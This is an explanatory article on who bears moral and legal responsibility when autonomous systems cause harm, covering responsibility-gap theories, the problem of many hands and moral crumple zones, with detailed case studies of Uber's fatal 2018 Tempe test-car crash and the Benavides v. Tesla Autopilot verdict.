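# Who answers for the ethics of autonomous systems: developers, companies and the decisions they make

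## What it means to be responsible for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and AI agents, which are AI models that are given a goal and a set of tools and then take many steps on their own to reach that goal. When an ordinary machine hurts someone, people suspect that its user or manufacturer is at fault. But an autonomous system can hurt someone in a way that no user chose and no manufacturer expected, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have disagreed for more than twenty years about who is responsible when that happens.

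In a hypothetical case, a small wheeled robot delivers groceries along the pavements of a town. The *developers* are the individuals who designed, trained and tested its software. The *company* employs the developers and builds and sells the robots. The *deployer* is a supermarket that bought twenty of them and put them to work. The *operator* watches ten of the robots on a screen in a back office and can stop any of them with a button. The software keeps learning from its rounds, and after some weeks the robot starts running close to the shop fronts because it loses less time there. Nobody instructed it to do this. One afternoon a woman steps out of a doorway, and the robot knocks her down, breaking her hip.

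### Kinds of responsibility

Who is responsible for the broken hip depends partly on what "responsible" means. Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, describes responsibility as a relation between a subject and the object the subject answers for, often with an authority who judges and usually with some sanction. In legal responsibility, the authority is a court and the sanction is punishment or payment. In moral responsibility, the authority is other people or one's own conscience, and the sanction is blame. Professional responsibility comes with a role. An engineer who signs off the robot's braking tests owes care to people on the pavement because she took on that job, and her employer or professional body may call her to account if she neglects it.

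Legal liability and moral blame often occur separately. The company may have to pay for the woman's operation even if nobody who works there did anything wrong. A developer who saw a worrying test result and kept quiet may deserve blame without ever being held liable in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate, and so overlook what else responsibility involves.

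Responsibility can also concern either the past or the future. *Backward-looking responsibility* means being answerable, through blame, punishment or payment, for something that has happened. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to see that something goes well or that a harm does not occur. In the weeks before the accident, the company had a forward-looking duty to find out how its robot behaved near doorways, and it would have had that duty even if the robot had never touched anybody. The two kinds are closely related because people mostly earn blame by neglecting a forward-looking duty.

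On the standard view, described in the Blog of the APA (2023), published by the American Philosophical Association, a person is to blame for something only if she controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. Both conditions assume that she contributed causally to the harm. People excuse themselves by denying one of these. The operator, who had perhaps a second to react to one picture out of ten, will deny that she had control. The developer will say that she could not have known. If everyone's excuse is good, there may be no one to blame.

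### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame, because nobody foresaw or controlled the system's behaviour. The idea goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines upset the traditional division of responsibility between users and manufacturers. Under that division, the user is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with a candle, for example, is to blame unless the candle exploded. The manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual, written or unwritten, that describes what the machine will do, but nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing.

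The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We may justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Programmers who train a neural network, or who let a simulated evolution write the program, no longer know exactly what the finished product contains and cannot check it for errors.
3. After release, the machine's surroundings shape its behaviour along with the original program.
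4. A useful machine of this kind has to learn while it works, and learning by trial and error means making mistakes while it works.
5. In many settings no human can supervise the machine, because it has better information than she does or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
6. We cannot do without such machines.

If all this is right, there is a growing class of harms for which we cannot justly hold anybody responsible. One of Matthias's examples is close to the delivery robot. Sony's toy dog AIBO could learn new movements, and Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias uses the claim that we cannot do without such machines to rule out the easy solution of leaving them in the laboratory.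 The argument that the gap exists does not depend on that claim.

Matthias's claim about machines learning while in use has held up least well. Many companies now train a network, freeze it, test it and release it, changing it only with the next update. If the robot's maker had done this, it could have checked for the habit of running along walls before release, though it still could not have found the habit by inspecting the network's numbers or tested the robot in every doorway in town. Matthias also requires too much knowledge for responsibility. In a footnote, he dismisses statistical knowledge (say, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance) because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But we routinely blame people who had only statistical knowledge, such as a drunk driver who knows that drinking makes a crash more likely but not whether he will hit anyone.

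In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and acts for reasons of its own. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

Sparrow rules out the designers. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who sent it into battle anyway accepted that risk. More importantly, a system with real autonomy can make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for the shells that land off target. Sparrow grants that this comparison may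 be close enough if "autonomous" means only "unpredictable". But a weapon that picks its own targets is supposed to be more than an inaccurate gun, and to the extent that it really chooses, the officer would be answering for choices he did not control. Holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and to be punished it would have to be able to suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No foreseeable machine comes close to meeting that condition. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them, yet cannot answer for what they do.

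Sparrow then adds a premise that Matthias does not have, that a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. His reason is that we owe at least that much to the people we kill. He therefore concludes that armies must not deploy fully autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias thinks we cannot give up learning machines.

Less of this applies to the delivery robot on the pavement than one might think. The premise about just war has no obvious peacetime counterpart, since most people accept that some injuries are accidents. The robot is also like the artillery in Sparrow's comparison. Its path was hard to predict, but nobody would say that it chose the woman. By his reasoning, then, whoever sent it out is responsible for what it did.

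### Replies to the gap

The most direct reply is that somebody is responsible for releasing the robot, even if nobody controlled its path at the time of the collision. Somebody chose to put it on the pavement when nobody could control where it went. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a manager who puts a vehicle on the public road, knowing that she cannot sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour, is culpable for that decision. This reply is compatible with what Matthias says about opaque code, learning and failed supervision. But it doesn't follow that nobody met the conditions of knowledge and control, because the manager controlled the release and knew that she could not sufficiently predict or explain the vehicle's behaviour.

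Matthias anticipates this in a footnote about lifts, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* them if it failed to advertise the dangers. But he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The woman with the broken hip would not see it as a different point. His remark about safer systems also relies on the premise that we cannot do without learning machines, which is more plausible for planetary exploration than for groceries.

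Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that this reply is more controversial for developers, who have less say in such decisions than managers do. It also justifies blame only if the release was unreasonable. Suppose the company tested the robots for a year, published the results and capped their speed, and they now injure fewer people than the delivery vans they replaced. The company controlled the release, but its decision was defensible, so the responsibility gap returns.

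The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept Matthias's conclusion but deny that it is a moral problem. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their view, bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. The same can hold for AI if it lowers both the total risk and the risk to each person, and if the tolerance for failure is as low as technology allows. But somebody has to decide what technology allows. If engineers decide, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect of them, and the public may reasonably disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that courts have been moving away from letting doctors alone define medical negligence, for much the same reason.

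Their own main reply is that there are several gaps, with different causes and remedies. This contradicts Matthias's opening premise, which treats responsibility as one thing with one set of conditions. Knowledge and control are conditions of blame, or *culpability*. They matter less for *moral accountability*, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. The developers can owe the woman an account of how they trained the robot even if nobody is to blame. If the town council ran the robots, its officials would also owe the public an explanation (*public accountability*), but might be unable to give one because a private contractor had all the knowledge. The last kind, *active responsibility*, is the duty to prevent harm. A gap arises here when engineers or managers do not recognise the duty or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

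Making the software explainable would not close all of these gaps. An explanation that experts piece together after a crash does not help anyone foresee it. Liability laws would get the woman her money, but may do little to make a manager think about doorways beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose instead to design the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the reasons of the people who matter, including pedestrians' safety. For each of its actions, at least one person in the chain should understand the system's abilities and limits and know that she may have to answer for that action. The supermarket would have to find such a person before the first delivery. The proposal is, as they acknowledge, an outline that needs more work. A company could easily satisfy the letter of it by writing a junior employee's name on a form.

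*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current notion of a responsibility gap defective and splits it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, writing about opaque AI in medicine, accept that the gaps are real and serious, and suggest that the people involved voluntarily take on some of the responsibility even though they are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy.

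Another reply questions the assumption that only individuals can be responsible. Matthias speaks of "the machine's manufacturer (or, in our case, the programmer)", as if the two were the same. Sparrow considers the designers, the officer and the machine, but never the arms company or the army as a body. Stahl lists what people usually require of a responsible subject: awareness, an understanding of its position, the ability to react to reward and punishment, agency, rationality and the power to effect change. It is doubtful that a company has awareness, but it makes decisions by settled procedures, changes course when fines hurt, and can recall every robot it has sold, which no developer can do. It may also have knowledge that none of its employees has. If customer service received complaints about near misses and engineering received the test logs, the company had both and could have put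 them together.

One objection to holding companies responsible is that they have "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. They add that companies and bureaucracies can produce culpability gaps by themselves, and that a rich company can simply pay the fine. These are good reasons not to let the company's responsibility replace that of the people inside it, but weaker reasons for denying that the company has any.

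*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2024) proposes treating responsibility as a social role that people and machines divide between them. Under this view, the machine could bear some responsibility, a possibility Sparrow ruled out. This is a minority view, and it still leaves ultimate responsibility with humans.

### The problem of many hands

The problem of dividing responsibility among the people in a company is older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming everyone collectively, because he thought both distort the notion of responsibility. He proposed instead to ask whether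 each person contributed causally and acted willingly, and then to examine their excuses. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds the practical worry that the problem makes failures harder to investigate and correct. According to a review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he assigns the major responsibility to those who design an institution and some to its junior staff, measured by what an average person in their position could have accomplished.

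Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing. In 1996 she listed four barriers to accountability for software, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and firms owning software without being liable for it. Her example of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives helped make it that the responsibility of the key individuals was hard to see.

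In a responsibility gap, the necessary knowledge and control are missing, whereas in a problem of many hands they are divided among several people. Suppose a developer noticed the robot running along walls and thought it harmless, a sales manager had the top speed raised to win the contract, the supermarket sent robots out at closing time, when the doorways are busiest, and someone in accounts decided that one operator could watch ten of them. None of these alone would have broken the woman's hip. Before anyone concludes that there is a gap, it is worth checking whether the people involved had enough knowledge and control between them.

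AI agents make checking harder. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at a Harvard research centre, on agents that divide a task among thousands of subagents, making it hard for any human to reconstruct the chain of decisions. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

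### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest. Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human operator who had little control over events may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish notes that the concept explains who ends up filling gaps in accountability, but not why those gaps arise.

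Her best example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed over control, and a startled pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The controls also gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. News reports led with the confused crew. Elish finds a deeper cause in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the human the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the human can be said to have malfunctioned.

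After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps they needed, but no instrument in the control room showed them the cooling water level directly.

Two famous accidents don't show how common the pattern is, and Elish gives a counterexample. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 largely escaped blame because investigators had spent months on the case, and had found the manufacturer at fault, before the press took it up. So the danger seems greatest when an accident is public and the inquiry has barely started, as with Uber's test car in Tempe. Something similar may happen in offices. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an interview study of 16 American workers who use AI systems in their jobs. Some of them had to explain and defend decisions the system had made and they could not change,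 such as the refusal of a loan. The sample is tiny, and the researchers picked it for contrast.

In the robot case, the operator is the crumple zone, the person who absorbs the blame. She had a stop button and did not press it, and that is more likely to make headlines than the staffing ratio.

### Promises, reviews and four questions

Companies try to deal with some of this in advance. *AI principles* are a company's published statement of the values it will follow and the uses it will refuse. In an *ethics review*, people examine a project's possible harms and may have the power to advise on it, change it or stop it. How much the review can achieve depends largely on which of these powers they have. The robot's maker might have promised never to put speed ahead of pedestrians, and a reviewer might have asked about doorways, but neither would have prevented the accident unless somebody acted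 on it. The promise would still be evidence that the company said it accepted a duty, and the minutes of the review would be evidence of what it knew.

This suggests four questions to ask about a real case. The first is who decided. In the robot's case, this means finding the people who approved the release, the top speed and the ratio of ten robots to one operator, since those were the decisions somebody controlled. The second is who objected. If a tester wrote a memo about shop fronts, the company can no longer claim that nobody could have known, and it is worth finding out what happened to the memo and to the tester. The third is what the company had promised, and to whom. The fourth is who bore the consequences. The woman did, first of all, and after her it may be the operator, who is the easiest to replace, the manager who raised the speed, or the company's shareholders.

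## Uber's test car in Tempe: engineering choices and the operator who was convicted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Five years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors never charged Uber.

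The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent future ones. It does not assign blame, so its finding of "probable cause" is not a verdict, though it is easy to mistake for one. The law also bars its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages.

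### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was doing 44 mph, just under the limit, in the right-hand lane. Herzberg came from the central reservation on the left, where there was no crossing. It was dark, but the street was lit. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go | Car and operator |
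|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detects her, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
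| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Too late to steer around her; a one-second delay begins |
| 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel at 39 mph |

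Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her, and the software tracked her until impact. But for four of those seconds, the software predicted only that she would stay still or travel along the next lane in the same direction as the car, and neither prediction required the car to brake.

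### The engineering decisions

The software predicted movement partly by assigning each object a goal typical of its kind, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Uber's developers had provided no such goal for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software could still have determined from Herzberg's speed that she was walking across the road, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributes to the same omission.

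Uber had anticipated that its cars would encounter jaywalkers, but its software made no allowance for them. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

A second decision made the first one worse. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate a direction, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly. Plotting her positions without regard to the labels would have shown her crossing the road towards the car's lane.

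In an emergency, Uber's software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The developers had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact.

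Uber said that it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. That worry was reasonable, since its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB accepts that a short pause can make sense in a system under development. The decision not to brake once a crash was certain is harder to defend.

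It is unclear how much the delay itself worsened the crash. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to a little under 20. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, so most of the chance to save her had already passed by then.

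The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and might have saved Herzberg even at that late stage, but Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own software was driving. It did so because Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed.

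Each of these decisions had some justification on its own, and any system under development will have gaps. The NTSB criticized Uber for repeatedly removing layers of protection without replacing them. Vasquez was the only layer left, and the car did not alert her until a fifth of a second before the impact.

### One operator and few checks

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber required two people in every test car, one behind the wheel to watch the road and one in the passenger seat to log anything unusual on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new dashboard tablet had made the logging simple enough for one operator, and that having one operator per car let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators.

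The tablet did make logging easier. But the second person had also kept watch and, as the NTSB points out, had reminded the first of what she was there to do. A colleague sitting next to her would probably have deterred her from streaming a television programme.

With that colleague gone, the main check on an operator's attention was a camera pointed at her. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss operators who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. Uber therefore knew that operators were using phones, and because supervisors checked so rarely, the true number was probably higher.

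Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings. She had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, about 23 minutes before the car hit Herzberg, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road. If her earlier shifts were similar, a supervisor could have noticed her looking away by watching a few minutes of video.

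Uber's self-driving unit employed more than a thousand people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations assessed those risks in addition to running operations, and had no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the cars running and for judging when they should stop. The company's stated commitments were a list of core values and a set of rules for operators.

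Arizona required very little more. A company that tested with an operator on board did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

### The warning five days earlier

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, emailed the leaders of the self-driving unit to warn that the software was dangerous, that some operators lacked proper training, and that Uber kept others on after repeated mistakes. Efrati reported the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, published by the technology news site The Information. According to Gizmodo Australia, Miller sent it to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, its head of software, Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers.

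SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February." Alphr's *Uber aware cars were “routinely in accidents” just days before fatal accident* mentions a near-collision in which only the other driver prevented a crash, and a car that drove along the pavement for several metres. Miller complained that days or weeks went by before anyone reviewed such incidents. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also proposed putting the second person back in each car.

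Miller's figure for February is hard to reconcile with the 37 incidents in Uber's records for the previous year and a half. Those records cover only cars in autonomous mode, so he may have counted incidents involving manually driven cars, or scrapes that Uber never recorded. His complaints about training, discipline and the missing second operator closely match what the NTSB found twenty months later, though its report does not mention his email.

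Five days after Miller sent the email, Vasquez was alone in the test car on Mill Avenue. Miller left Uber for another job that month. Five days gave the executives little time to reorganise the test programme, but they could have suspended it, as Uber did in every city the day after the crash. They could not have learned from the email that the software would fail to recognise a woman with a bicycle. But anyone who had read it could not claim, after 13 March, to be unaware that the arrangement they relied on to catch such failures was not working.

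### The probable cause and the criminal cases

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to pay less attention when they supervise a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg had crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs (her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine), and that Arizona's transport department had exercised too little oversight.

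The most important legal decision about Uber had been made eight months earlier. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons and did not mention individual managers. She doubted that the video of the collision showed what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, recommended an expert analysis, and sent the case back.

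Polk sent the case back on the basis that Uber was no longer a suspect, which removed the Maricopa office's conflict. So when the NTSB criticized the company that November, the case was with an office that had already had to step aside from judging Uber. That office could have referred the company to another office again, but it charged only Vasquez.

Connecticut Public (2020) reported in September that Vasquez had pleaded not guilty to negligent homicide. Her lawyers later asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, arguing that the jurors had not heard critical information, Phoenix New Times reported. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. KTNV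 reported that, under the plea agreement, her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The company laid Vasquez off when it left Tempe.

### The phone and the crumple zone

Vasquez was the only person convicted and the lowest-ranking person involved, which is consistent with Elish's moral crumple zone. But the label fits only if she had little control, and there is a good deal of evidence that she had more than that.

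Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show, *The Voice*, for the whole trip. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes. The Tempe police found a similar proportion over a shorter stretch of the drive, almost 7 minutes out of nearly 22, according to Courthouse News. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash, but its data show no input from her.

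Her lawyers later argued in a letter, described in ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*, that she was reading work messages on her work phone, not watching television. The streaming records cannot rule this out because they prove only that the show was playing, and the spot she looked at was outside the camera's view. She was looking away from the road in either case, but if the lawyers were right, some of the blame would shift to Uber, depending on whether it expected operators to keep up with messages while the car was moving.

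The NTSB thinks it would have helped if Vasquez had been watching. It calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. That estimate may be a little generous, because Vasquez was supervising the car, not driving it. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misread an object. An operator who saw Herzberg three seconds away would first have had to wonder whether the car was about to brake by itself. Still, two seconds of hard braking would at least have made the impact much slower.

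Marc Green, a specialist in human vision and reaction times, thinks the investigators drew the wrong conclusion from their own evidence. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after so many uneventful trips round the same route (73, by the NTSB's count). He therefore finds it inexplicable that the operator was named as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He adds that the idea of "complacency" places the fault inside the operator's head.

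Green has a point. The NTSB writes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and it calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. It is hard to blame someone mainly for a typical lapse. But his argument works better for a wandering mind than for watching a television programme. People cannot choose to stay alert for hours, but Vasquez could have left her phone in a bag, and she knew that Uber banned phones. Elish's best example, Air France Flight 447, is different because the pilots were trying to fly the aeroplane.

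Uber's share of the responsibility did not depend on what Vasquez was doing with her phone. If she had left it in her bag and kept her eyes on the road, her mind could still have drifted after the seventy-third loop, and she could have reacted too late. Prosecutors would then have had a much weaker case against her, and perhaps none. Uber would still have used software that did not account for jaywalkers, disabled the brakes, left the passenger seat empty and let the recordings go unwatched.

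The crumple zone idea describes part of what happened, because Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. But she was to blame for something she did and could have avoided, and endangerment is not an absurd description of it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He applied the word "complacency" to Uber as well, for deciding that things were going so well that it no longer needed a second person in the car. Neither the report nor Polk's letter names the people who made that decision.

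### What Uber changed

Uber went back to public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had reversed nearly every decision described above. The software now allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and kept an object's history when its classification changed. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the car would brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

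All this took nine months, so it is hard to argue that the earlier dangers were unavoidable. But some of the fixes are easier to make in a slower car. Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

Uber again put two people in each car. A new camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and it sent a report to a supervisor. Operators now signed the phone policy individually. Uber also set up a safety department, separate from the developers and the testing teams, under someone with long experience of the work. The company expected to take four or five years to put a full safety management system in place.

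Uber also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee raise a safety problem and ask for testing to stop. Miller had no such procedure and had to write to seven executives and lawyers. In 2020, Efrati reported that another manager in the unit had sent a long email to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The manager wrote that the car still struggled with simple manoeuvres and that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us".

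## Tesla's Autopilot before a jury: dividing fault between driver and company

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot. No court had weighed Uber's engineering against its operator's conduct, because Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which the driver killed a 22-year-old woman. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and held Tesla liable for about $243 million in damages.

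### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On the night of 25 April, he was driving on a two-lane rural road a few miles from home with Autopilot on. He was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

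In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts and decided which claims could go to trial. Autopilot combined cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, which means the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Autopilot did not stop for stop signs or red lights, and McGee knew that. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

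The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this type of road. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, while Autopilot kept steering. The cruise control does not brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and the car displayed a message saying so 66 seconds before the crash. The two sides never agreed on whether pressing the pedal also disabled the emergency braking. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

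### The plaintiffs' three complaints

Angulo and the family of Benavides argued, first, that McGee should not have been able to use Autopilot on that road. Tesla's owner's manual warned that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The conditions that engineers design a system for are its *operational design domain*. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to confine such systems to their domain. Tesla did not respond. Cadillac confined its Super Cruise system by *geofencing*, which lets the software engage only on approved roads. Tesla could probably have done something similar, since its cruise control already applied a lower speed limit away from highways and so must have had some way to tell the roads apart.

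The second complaint was that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly. The car measured attention by the pressure of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the fatal drive, and he often pulled over to do this and carried on. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, said Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. Under that rule, a driver with McGee's record would have lost Autosteer repeatedly, though it might not have been disabled on 25 April.

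Third, the plaintiffs said Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 the chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car would brake for anything dense in its path, even an alien spaceship. Two days before the crash, he predicted that by the following year at the latest, a human who intervened would make the car less safe.

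There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk say any of this, but the statements still mattered under Florida's definition of a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, even when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Those expectations depend partly on what the company has told the public, whether or not a particular driver heard it. Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Bloom dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation, however, because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said.

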